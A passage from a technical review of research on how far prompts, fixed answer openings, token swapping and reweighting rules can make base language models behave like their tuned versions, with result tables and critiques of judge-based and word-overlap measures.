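On first turns, where the model answers a single question, prompting did surprisingly well compared with fine-tuning. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods performed almost identically with up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt.

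Fine-tuning was clearly better than prompting on follow-up questions, even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges. As the number of examples grew, the fine-tuned models got better at these questions and the prompted models got worse. Fine-tuned Mistral performed almost as well as the official tuned version.

An example from Askell and colleagues may explain the difference. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list will not predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will pick up the pattern of counting more readily. A prompt is part of the text the model continues, so after a series of unrelated single exchanges, the model tends to predict another. Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions in general, without making the next answer look like one more item in a list.

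Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each method changes the next-token probabilities of Mistral 7B v0.2 on 25 SkillMix responses. With URIAL in the prompt, the KL divergence from the base model was large for the first few tokens and then fell to about zero. After fine-tuning on only three examples, the divergence was larger on average and never fell to zero. This suggests that URIAL mainly affects how an answer starts. But all the models were given the same good answers, so the result doesn't show how well a prompted base model would continue on its own.

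### Tests on later and smaller models

Hua and colleagues looked for better examples than URIAL's by measuring how much each candidate changed a base model's scores. They took the 20 best from a set of ordinary conversations and the 20 best from a set of harmful requests, had GPT-4o rewrite them in various styles, and searched for the best combination of three. Their most balanced prompt uses two long, friendly, well-organised answers and a refusal that offers useful advice. On Lin and colleagues' requests, it scored higher than URIAL with Llama 2 7B (4.16 against 4.15) and Mistral 7B (4.60 against 4.50), but slightly lower with OLMo 7B (3.48 against 3.51).

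Hua and colleagues also report that this approach let the first Mistral base model beat its tuned version on all three of their benchmarks. This confirms Lin and colleagues' result for the same pair. But URIAL did best with this pair and one other in Zhao and colleagues' test, so the result is weak evidence about stronger tuned models.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested URIAL on somewhat newer models. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the five qualities other than safety. All the models answered in English except Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque:

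| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64% |

URIAL closed most of the gap for the EuroLLM models but only about a third for the two English Llama models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest this is because the tuned Llama models had preference training and the EuroLLM models did not. If so, a prompt can replace much of the effect of SFT but much less of what preference training adds. The two families also differ in their pretraining and SFT data, so the comparison can't show whether preference training is the cause.

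The largest gap for Llama 3.1 8B was in depth, where the base model prompted with URIAL scored 3.16 and the tuned model scored 4.51. Their safety scores were nearly equal, at 4.79 and 4.93. The prompt was less reliable in other languages, and in Spanish the prompted Llama model's safety score was 1.24 points lower. Using 12 examples instead of three reduced the overall gap in English from 0.76 to 0.48 points and raised the prompted EuroLLM 9B's score slightly above that of its tuned version.

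Current base models may need less help from a prompt. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) finds in sample outputs that Qwen3 base models already write well-organised answers with numbered lists and a consistent persona, while Llama 3 base models often repeat definitions or echo the prompt. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gets answers from the Olmo 3 base model with three examples, and tests them with and without list and emphasis markers because examples also influence formatting. However, it measures the similarity of the answers, not their quality. Vergara-Browne and colleagues scored Olmo 3 with URIAL-style prompts, but on mathematics, translation and checkable instructions rather than general requests. The evidence on the judged quality of prompted base models therefore comes from models from 2023 and 2024, and the gap between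 base and tuned models could be smaller or larger today.

### Limits of judge scores

Most of these results depend on scores from a language model, which may favour a particular style. Lin and colleagues modelled URIAL's examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to score the resulting answers. Human judges agreed with the GPT-based comparisons 88% of the time, so the scores aren't arbitrary. But people can also rate a polite, well-organised answer more highly than its content deserves.

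Hua and colleagues' experiments show how strongly style can affect scores. Adding one of their ordinary examples to the prompt lowered a base model's engagement score by an average of 0.56. After GPT-4o rewrote the same examples to be longer, friendlier and better organised, adding one raised the score by an average of 1.32. The gain in factual accuracy also rose, from 0.77 to 1.26. The new style may have helped the model use its existing knowledge, or the judge may have given answers higher accuracy scores because they were confident and detailed. GPT-4o both rewrote the examples and scored the answers, so the results can't separate these explanations. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour text similar to their own training data.

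Answer length is a related problem. Hua and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain their gains, since some of their prompts beat URIAL with shorter answers. But their best-scoring prompt on an older version of AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length, produced longer answers than URIAL with all three models. With Mistral, its answers averaged 277 words, compared with 197 for URIAL.

Judges can also miss repetition. The prompted Llama 2 70B suggested ten murder mystery twists, but the last six are versions of one idea, in which the killer turns out to be someone the reader took for a victim, a witness, a red herring or the like. GPT-4 gave the answer full marks on all five qualities and described the ten ideas as unique.

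An average score can also hide serious failures. A model that scores 4.5 on 95% of requests and 1 on the rest averages about 4.3, the same as a model that always scores 4.3, but users would find it much less reliable. Ponce and Etchegoyhen therefore counted two kinds of failure separately: answers that ran on until they reached the 2,048-token limit, and unrequested code. Llama 3.2 1B failed in one of these ways on 23.75% of requests without examples and on 13.4% with URIAL, and its tuned version did so less often. Ponce and Etchegoyhen note that a judge sometimes gives such answers a reasonable score even though they are unusable.

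Finally, these scores contain almost no information about output distributions, since nearly all the experiments produced only one answer per request. To find out whether a prompted base model writes what its tuned version would, researchers have to compare the texts themselves, as Lake and colleagues did.

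## Prompting a base model and measuring how closely its outputs match

Lake and colleagues tested whether a prompted base model writes what its tuned version would, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. They compared the texts themselves because very different answers can earn the same score from a judge. With the most informative prompt, the Llama 2 base model's closest answers shared almost as many words with the chat model's answers as the chat model's answers share with each other. But that prompt included a summary of the answer to be imitated, and the score counted only the best of five attempts, so the result is better evidence that a base model can write similar answers than that it usually does.

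### Prompts that reveal more and more

Lake and colleagues tried six prompts. Each contains three example questions with answers, but they differ in how much they reveal about the tuned model:

- *Human-written answers.* This is the URIAL prompt, which shows how an assistant writes but contains nothing from the tuned model.
- *The tuned model's answers to the same three questions.* These show its phrasing and typical length. Llama-2-Chat's answer about the detective, for example, begins "As a responsible AI language model" and lists ten strategies.
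- *The tuned model's answers to random questions.* The questions come from the test set, but never include the one the base model has to answer.
- *The tuned model's answers to similar questions.* An embedding model finds the three questions closest to the one being asked.
- *The tuned model's answers that resemble the target.* The researchers take the tuned model's answer to the test question and look for the three answers most like it. The base model doesn't receive the target answer, but the target determines which examples it gets.
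- *A summary of the target.* GPT-4 summarises the tuned model's answer to the test question, and the base model receives the summary before it writes. The three examples also have summaries, which show how to expand one into a full answer.

The summaries can be detailed. In the example about renewable energy, Llama-2-Chat's answer lists ten sources, from solar power to green gas, and the summary names all ten in the same order. A base model given a summary like this has to write the explanations but not choose what to include.

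### The score and the results

Lake and colleagues scored similarity by word overlap, after removing common words such as "the" and reducing the rest to their stems. For each question, they took one answer from the tuned model and five from the base model, and kept the highest of the five overlaps. For comparison, they measured the average overlap between the tuned model's own answers to the same question. They used the same questions as in their study of variety, the 434 on controversial topics (ConflictingQA) and the 50 open-ended ones (LIMA-OE).

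The table gives the results for Llama 2. "Best" and "average" refer to the overlap between the base model's five answers and the chat model's answer. "With each other" refers to the overlap among the five answers.

| Prompt | ConflictingQA, best | ConflictingQA, average | ConflictingQA, with each other | LIMA-OE, best | LIMA-OE, average | LIMA-OE, with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
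| Human-written answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Chat model's answers, same questions | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Random questions | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Similar questions | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Answers like the target | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Summary of the target | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
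| *Llama-2-Chat itself* | | | 0.36 | | | 0.34 |

On LIMA-OE, the summary prompt's best-of-five score is 0.33, and the chat model's overlap with itself is 0.34. On ConflictingQA, the figures are 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the right prompt can bring out the tuned model's behaviour without fine-tuning.

Human-written examples account for most of the improvement. On ConflictingQA they raised the best-of-five score by 0.13, while the chat model's own answers added at most 0.03 and the summary another 0.04. Examples from random questions worked about as well as examples chosen to suit each question.

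GPT-4 also rated how well answers written with the summaries matched the chat model's, on 30 questions from each set. It gave 0 for little match, 1 for matching content in a different format, and 2 for matching content and format. The averages were 1.73 on LIMA-OE and 1.40 on ConflictingQA, so between 40% and 70% of the ConflictingQA answers received full marks. When Lake and colleagues read the answers themselves, they also found more departures from the chat model's style on ConflictingQA.

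For the Mistral models, the summary prompt's best-of-five score equalled the tuned model's overlap with itself on ConflictingQA (0.35) and exceeded it on LIMA-OE (0.35 against 0.29). The base model was version 0.1, but the tuned model was version 0.2, which Mistral trained from a later base model. This pair therefore shows that one model can imitate another quite closely, but it isn't a comparison of the same model before and after tuning.

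### Why the best of five can mislead

The headline comparison sets the base model's closest match to the chat model against the chat model's average similarity to itself. When both figures are averages, the base model scores 0.28 to the chat model's 0.34 on LIMA-OE, and 0.25 to 0.36 on ConflictingQA. A typical base model answer is therefore noticeably less similar to a chat model answer than another chat model answer would be. The closest matches could also be compared for both models. Lake and colleagues plot the chat model's closest matches with itself, but the 0.34 and 0.36 they quote are averages. On LIMA-OE, the chat model's least similar answers overlap by 0.28. If its scores spread evenly around 0.34, its most similar answers would overlap by about 0.40, well above the base model's 0.33.

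The invented example of kitten names shows that two very different models can pass such a comparison. Five answers from the prompted base model include the tuned model's choice about 76% of the time, although a single answer matches only 25% of the time. The tuned model agrees with itself only 73% of the time. Using an average doesn't completely solve the problem. A model that always said Luna, the tuned model's most common answer, would match the tuned model 85% of the time, which is also more than 73%.

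The summary also gives the base model information about the target answer that isn't available to the chat model when it generates a new answer. If the target answer recommended three unusual books, the summary could name them, and the base model would score higher for using words it might never have chosen otherwise. A user who wanted to replace the chat model with a prompted base model wouldn't have this summary, because writing it requires the chat model's answer. The prompts without summaries are therefore more realistic, and their best-of-five scores were between 0.24 and 0.29.

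The overlap between different assistants gives a baseline for those scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which comes from a different company and has different training data, had a best-of-five score of 0.29 against Llama-2-Chat on LIMA-OE, and no prompt without a summary scored higher. On ConflictingQA, Mistral-Instruct scored 0.25 against Llama-2-Chat, while the base model scored 0.26 or 0.27 with the chat model's answers as examples. Most of the resemblance these prompts produce could therefore be the overlap between any two assistants answering the same question.

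Word overlap also measures meaning poorly. In an example on Lake and colleagues' poster, the unprompted base model answers the question "Is Pluto a planet" with "Pluto is NOT a planet". This answer has an overlap of only 0.02 with the chat model's long explanation, although both reach the same conclusion. The software library they used lists "not" among the common words to remove, so the score could count "Pluto is a planet" and "Pluto is not a planet" as identical.

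Two longer answers on the poster score 0.34 and 0.45. The 0.45 answer closely resembles the chat model's in content and tone, and Lake and colleagues use it to argue that the similarities they observe are high enough to count as imitation. But the average best-of-five scores for the summary prompt, 0.31 and 0.33, are closer to the score of the 0.34 answer. That answer covers much of the same material as the chat model's but, unlike the chat model's, opens with "Hi there!" and ends by inviting further questions.

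Finally, Lake and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which removes many unlikely tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that these tokens probably make a base model's answers worse when it samples from its full distribution. The results may also not apply to larger models, or to other tasks such as code, rewriting and summaries, which Lake and colleagues left out when they selected LIMA-OE.

### Coverage and equality

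Lake and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They expect a prompted base model's responses to vary more than those of its tuned version, and ask only whether some of them come close enough to "cover" the tuned model's responses. The best of five samples is a reasonable measure of that. If 13% of a base model's answers are close to the target, five attempts will include a close one about half the time. Coverage within five attempts is therefore a much stronger finding than a tiny probability of writing the right answer.

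Coverage is the second of the three standards of success, resembling samples. It supports the claim that tuning selects from behaviour the base model already has, at least for questions like these. In their conclusion, Lake and colleagues also call the outputs "distributionally very similar", which suggests the third standard, equal distribution, but their experiment doesn't establish that.

Their variety figures for Llama 2 show the opposite. On ConflictingQA, URIAL closed only about a third of the gap between the base and chat models in how much five answers overlap, and the summary closed slightly less than half. On LIMA-OE, the summary closed about four fifths. The answers written with a summary were also about a quarter shorter than the chat model's. With Mistral, however, the summary made the base model's answers on LIMA-OE more alike (0.38) than the tuned model's (0.29). A prompt that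 describes one answer makes all five attempts resemble it, so it can leave the base model with less variety than the tuned model, even though Llama 2 kept more.

One can combine these figures into a rough distance between the distributions. *Model Equality Testing* uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes the average similarity within each model's samples and subtracts the similarity between the two models:

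$$\mathrm{MMD} = S_{\text{base, base}} + S_{\text{tuned, tuned}} - 2\, S_{\text{base, tuned}}.$$

If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With word overlap as the similarity, Lake and colleagues' averages give a distance between the Llama 2 models of 0.45 on ConflictingQA without examples, 0.19 with URIAL and 0.12 with the summary. On LIMA-OE the distances are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08. URIAL therefore removes about 58% of the distance on ConflictingQA and a third on LIMA-OE. The figures for the summary probably understate the distance, because the base model's answers depend on the target. A distance of zero wouldn't prove the distributions are equal, since different texts can contain the same words.

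### A test of equal distribution

In a proper test, researchers would give both models the same new questions, using one fixed prompt for the base model that they wrote without seeing the tuned model's answers to those questions. They would sample both models at a temperature of 1, with no top-p limit or repetition penalty. The tuned model ends an answer with a special token, while a base model with URIAL closes the quotation marks. Researchers would have to treat these endings as equivalent, or this trivial difference could dominate the result.

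A classifier can then try to tell the outputs apart. Researchers collect equal numbers of answers from both models, train the classifier on some and test it on the rest. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes this as a general way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, the classifier can only guess, and will be right about 50% of the time. If they don't, the best possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance, TV:

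$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV}).$$

In the kitten example, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6 and the best accuracy is 80%, which a classifier reaches by guessing "tuned" whenever the name is Luna. A real classifier may miss differences, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. An accuracy near 50% could mean that the models are alike or that the classifier is poor.

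In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind on about 10,000 texts per model. Their classifier distinguished the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, which implies a TV of at least about 0.94. But the base model had no assistant prompt. In the study's other comparisons, base models continued web pages while tuned models answered chat requests. If that was also true here, some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the different kinds of prompt rather than from the tuning.

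The study also tested how well a classifier could identify which of four instruction-tuned models from different companies wrote a response. It was right 96.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Asking all the models for a short paragraph lowered this to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without lists or other formatting lowered it to 91.4%. So a prompt that makes a base model's answers look like an assistant's may still leave many of the clues a classifier uses. Sampling settings mattered much less. The classifier was at most 59.6% accurate at telling apart one model's outputs under two different settings.

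Exact equality is too strict a target, because even models trained on the same data can produce distinguishable outputs. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three models of different sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A classifier identified which model wrote a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and further experiments found that different random starting weights alone can make outputs distinguishable. *Model Equality Testing* detected that brief fine-tuning on computer code changed how a Llama 3 model continued Wikipedia passages. A prompted base model would therefore almost certainly fail a test of exact equality. A more informative test would compare its distance from the tuned model with the distance between two tuned models that differ only in their random seed.

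Measuring KL divergence over complete responses would add information that a classifier can't provide, because accuracy stops rising once the outputs are easy to separate. The researchers would need to measure it in both directions. The divergence from the tuned model to the base model shows whether the base model covers the tuned model's responses. It is only 0.69 nats for a base model that invents further questions half the time and otherwise matches its tuned version. The divergence in the other direction shows how much the base model writes that the tuned model would not, and it is about 6.2 nats if the tuned model invents such questions once in a million responses.

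Estimates of KL divergence from a few samples can be very noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise by computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. The estimate is still correct on average.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, propose an approximation that takes less computation. They take a fixed set of questions and answers and record the log-probability that each model gives to each answer. Half the variance of the difference between two models' log-probabilities approximates the KL divergence between the models. The method treats the same model with a different prompt as a different distribution, so it could show whether a prompt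 moves a base model toward its tuned version. Oyama and colleagues tested simpler prompt changes, such as repeating the question or adding "Let's think step by step." The approximation assumes that the models are close to the distribution that produced the answers, which may not hold for a base model and a heavily tuned one. It is also the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish responses that the prompted base model fails to produce from responses that it produces but the tuned model doesn't.

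Researchers should also check whether the two models have the same entropy, because average similarity can be high even when one model repeats itself far more than the other. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and its instruction-tuned version, then grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.58. The average entropies were 2.16 and 0.83 nats, equivalent to about 8.7 and 2.3 equally common answers. Equal entropy is necessary for a match but not sufficient. A prompted base model that named 85% of kittens Milo and 5% Luna could have the same entropy as a tuned model with those percentages reversed, yet the two would disagree most of the time.

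### The closest existing tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied all these measures, or even the classifier alone, to both a base model with an assistant prompt and the tuned version of that same model. In a related comparison, *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how stories written by base and instruction-tuned models differ. Even when both received the same text to continue, the tuned models' stories were less varied, and using the chat format typically reduced their variety further. But the study left out prompts with examples, on the grounds that they introduce too much variation. That variation matters here because a prompt that works only with certain examples can't reliably replace tuning.

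*IA2* (2025) compared internal activations instead of outputs. Using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on tasks such as classifying news articles, it found little similarity between the activations of base models given examples and those of models fine-tuned with SFT. Duan and colleagues had found high similarity in Llama 2's final hidden states, so the result may depend on the models, tasks or layers compared. Different activations also don't rule out equal output distributions, because two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways.

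*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is the nearest example of the classifier test. It had three tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) imitate one another, then scored the answers with a classifier that could identify the true author 82.1% of the time. Telling a model which assistant to imitate raised the classifier's score for that assistant by an average of 6 percentage points. Showing the model three of that assistant's answers, without naming the assistant, raised the score by 21 points, and by 37.5 points when Gemini imitated GPT-4o. Judging by the classifier's accuracy, perfect imitation would have raised it by roughly 70 points. The instructions prohibited copying distinctive phrases from the examples, which probably made the imitation less complete. A base model might also imitate more freely than a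 tuned one, since it has no assistant style of its own to overcome.

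## Changing a few of the base model's token choices

Tuned models and their base models agree on most tokens given the same text, so changing the base model's choices where they differ might be enough to make it behave like the tuned model. Researchers have set the first words of an answer, swapped tokens between the two models and adjusted token probabilities with simple rules, leaving the base model to generate the rest. These changes can recover much of the gain from training. Nearly all the evidence concerns RLVR on mathematics and code, so it is only indirect evidence about RLHF.

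### Fixing the first words of an answer

With a prompt that asks for a step-by-step solution, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model gets 42% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, right. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised this to 78% by making every answer begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". (The prompt ends without a full stop, so the model usually supplies one.) This opening is two tokens long and contains no example or instruction. A version of the model trained with RLVR scores 75%.

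The researchers found such openings without using any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model was most likely to produce on 100 training problems. For each opening, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and the researchers chose the opening that made the final answers agree with each other most. On MATH-500, the opening they chose for Olmo scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings. An automated prompt optimiser with access to the correct answers produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which reached only 67%, though the researchers ran the optimiser just once per model.

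For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the best opening was "Alright,". The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct:

| Test | Olmo 3 7B, base | With opening | After RLVR | Qwen3 14B, base | With opening | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 23 (mathematics) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
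| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On the AIME problems, which are the hardest, the opening recovered only about half of Olmo's gain from training. It recovered all of Qwen's gain, but Qwen's training run was fairly short, at 300 steps.

The opening is so effective partly because the Olmo base model often doesn't attempt a solution. More than half of its answers to MATH-500 begin with a single line break, after which it tends to state an answer immediately or restate the problem. Only 25% of these answers are correct. When it begins with a blank line instead, it nearly always continues with "Okay" and is right 72% of the time. Without help, it solved 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score of 42% depends as much on how it starts its answers as on which problems it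 can solve.

Reinforcement learning made the good openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability of Olmo's opening rose from 14% to 65% (about 2.4 nats in log-odds), and that of Qwen's rose from 4% to 58% (about 3.5 nats). The researchers also had one Olmo model, base or trained, write the opening and the other continue. The base model got 78% right after the trained model's openings, while the trained model got only 44% right after the base model's. The 44% may understate how well the trained model can continue from the base model's openings, because the opening ran to just past the first blank line, and a short answer from the base model might have left nothing to continue. But the 78% is good evidence that most of the gain on MATH-500 came from the opening.

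A prompt can produce a shift of 2 or 3 nats, but an ordinary prompt may not favour the right opening. With four worked examples, the Olmo base model scored 39%, and adding the opening after them raised this to 67.5%. The solutions in the examples are short, which probably made the model more likely to write short ones too. The effect of reinforcement learning can also depend on the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 90% with the prompt it was trained on and 54% with a different one, and supplying an opening raised the lower score to 92%.

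The method doesn't work for every model. With the plain prompt, none of the openings tried with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model raised its score above 2%. The method also doesn't match full post-training. The Instruct and Think versions of the smaller Olmo model, which also had SFT and DPO, score 92.1% and 96.5% on MATH-500. The study also found that the first words of an answer affect which requests a base model refuses.

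### How training data gives an opening its effect

Developers often end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Olmo 3's mid-training data include synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions generated by language models. About 83% of the traces begin with "Okay".

To test whether this association makes the word effective, Wang and colleagues repeated a tenth of Olmo's mid-training on edited text. In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In another, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. The table shows the resulting scores on MATH-500, which are lower than the released model's because of the shorter training:

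| Word after the blank line | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay," also placed before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

When the model trained on the original text had to start with "Chicken", it wrote a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the algebra problem it was given. The model trained on the edited text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. After the full mid-training run, "Chicken" was about as effective as "Okay" (77% and 75%, respectively). In the last version, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the given one. This is strong evidence that associations in the training data can create or remove a word's effect on whether the model solves the problem.

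But an exact pairing in mid-training isn't necessary. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, probably because the model had already learned some of its effect in earlier pretraining. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 reasoning traces but was almost as effective as "Okay". People write "hmm" before thinking something over, so the model may have learned the connection from ordinary text.

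Instructions can become effective in the same way. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, slightly above the 15% for "Think step by step". Wording that works well on one base model may therefore fail on another trained on different text.

SmolLM3's pretraining also ended with a stage that included reasoning traces, and Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining data. A recent base model that reasons at length after one word may therefore be reproducing what it learned from the outputs of tuned models. Its reasoning supports the claim that reinforcement learning selects behaviour the base model already has, but is weaker evidence that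 this behaviour comes from human writing. A base model from 2025 may also be easier to prompt than one from 2023 because its training has already included some of what tuning used to add.

### Swapping tokens throughout an answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated the effect of a response's opening from that of later token choices. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR had raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RLVR.

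They then ran both models side by side, using the RL model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's and sampling from the base model elsewhere. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. To check whether some of this came from avoiding unlucky random choices at uncertain positions, the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's top choice wherever the models disagreed. Accuracy was then 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the RL model's choices.

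*Sparse but Critical* describes a similar experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its program changed models wherever the JS divergence between their next-token distributions exceeded a threshold. The researchers also ran the swap in reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the RL model's answers. The token counts below are averages per response and exclude swaps that left the token unchanged:

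| Test and training method | RL tokens inserted into base answers | Accuracy | Base tokens inserted into RL answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
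| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on one or two crucial words. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context, but the answers that followed them were more often wrong. Each inserted token becomes part of the context both models use to predict later tokens, so a few dozen tokens can change the course of a thousand-token answer.

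These experiments show that the gain comes from a few token choices, but they still require the RL model, because the program consults both models at every position. Specifying the changes also takes a good deal of information. The base answers in the first row of the table have roughly 1,000 tokens. Recording which 38 to change would take about 230 bits, and choosing among three likely tokens at each of those positions would take another 60. Since the right changes differ from one answer to the next, a fixed prompt would have to get the base model to determine them.

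Simple rules do not identify the right token changes. Zhang and colleagues studied an RL model that writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when they made the base model write "Wait" instead of a heading after a formula, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had never solved alone, about three quarters of the 9,099 replacements changed ordinary wording, and only 2.6% involved words such as "Alright" and "Wait". The base model's uncertainty helps predict where the two models will differ, but not which token is better.

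Swapping tokens also preserved more of the base model's variety than the RL model did. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), the RL model 3.2 and the mixture 9.7. Much of RLVR's accuracy gain can therefore be achieved with less loss of variety than RLVR causes.

Differences between models are concentrated at the start of sentences, and Li and colleagues used this to save computing time. A large reasoning model wrote the first few tokens of a sentence, and a smaller, weaker model usually finished it. This kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on mathematics and science tests. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but it shows that the first words of a sentence can strongly guide the rest.

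### Rules for following instructions

Fixed rules are more successful when the goal is to make a base model answer requests at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model:

- The probability of ending the answer increases slowly as the answer gets longer.
- Tokens that have already appeared become less likely.
- The probabilities of 15 words or symbols, including "I" and "should", change by fixed amounts whatever the context.

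A program multiplies each token's probability under the base model by the weight that the rules give it, then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y_t) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y_t)\; w(y_t).$$

For example, if a token has a probability of 40% and its weight is a tenth of every other token's, its new probability is about 6%.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the base model's greedily decoded answers with those of a Llama 2 model that had been through SFT on 1,030 examples. A language model judged the base model's answer better 2.4% of the time without the rules and 24.4% with them, where 50% would mean equal quality. The rules therefore help a great deal, but the base model still falls clearly short of a model that had only light supervised tuning and no RLHF.

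Other experiments in the same paper suggest why such small changes are enough to produce reasonable answers. The base model assigned a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a response written for a different instruction 80% of the time, about as often as the tuned model did. It can therefore match responses to requests fairly well, but it assigns a still higher probability to text that isn't a response. Training on responses without their instructions raised the win rate to 43%, and training only on poems raised it to 23%, but training on chess games left it at 2%.

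Ending on time and avoiding repetition are useful in almost any conversation, so the same shift can suit every question. Pausing to check a calculation helps only if the pause comes in the right place, which depends on the question. This difference is consistent with the "Wait" rules failing where the other rules worked.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Another approach uses only the base model and favours responses that already have a high probability under it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of every complete response to a power α, usually 4, and rescale. At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. KL-regularised reinforcement learning would have the same optimum if the reward were the base model's log-probability for the response and β were one third.

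Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a first token A has a probability of 40% and leads to one response, while B has a probability of 60% and leads to three responses, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model chooses A with a probability of 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses instead gives A a probability of 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or 57%. Sharpening complete responses therefore favours a token that leads to one likely response over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

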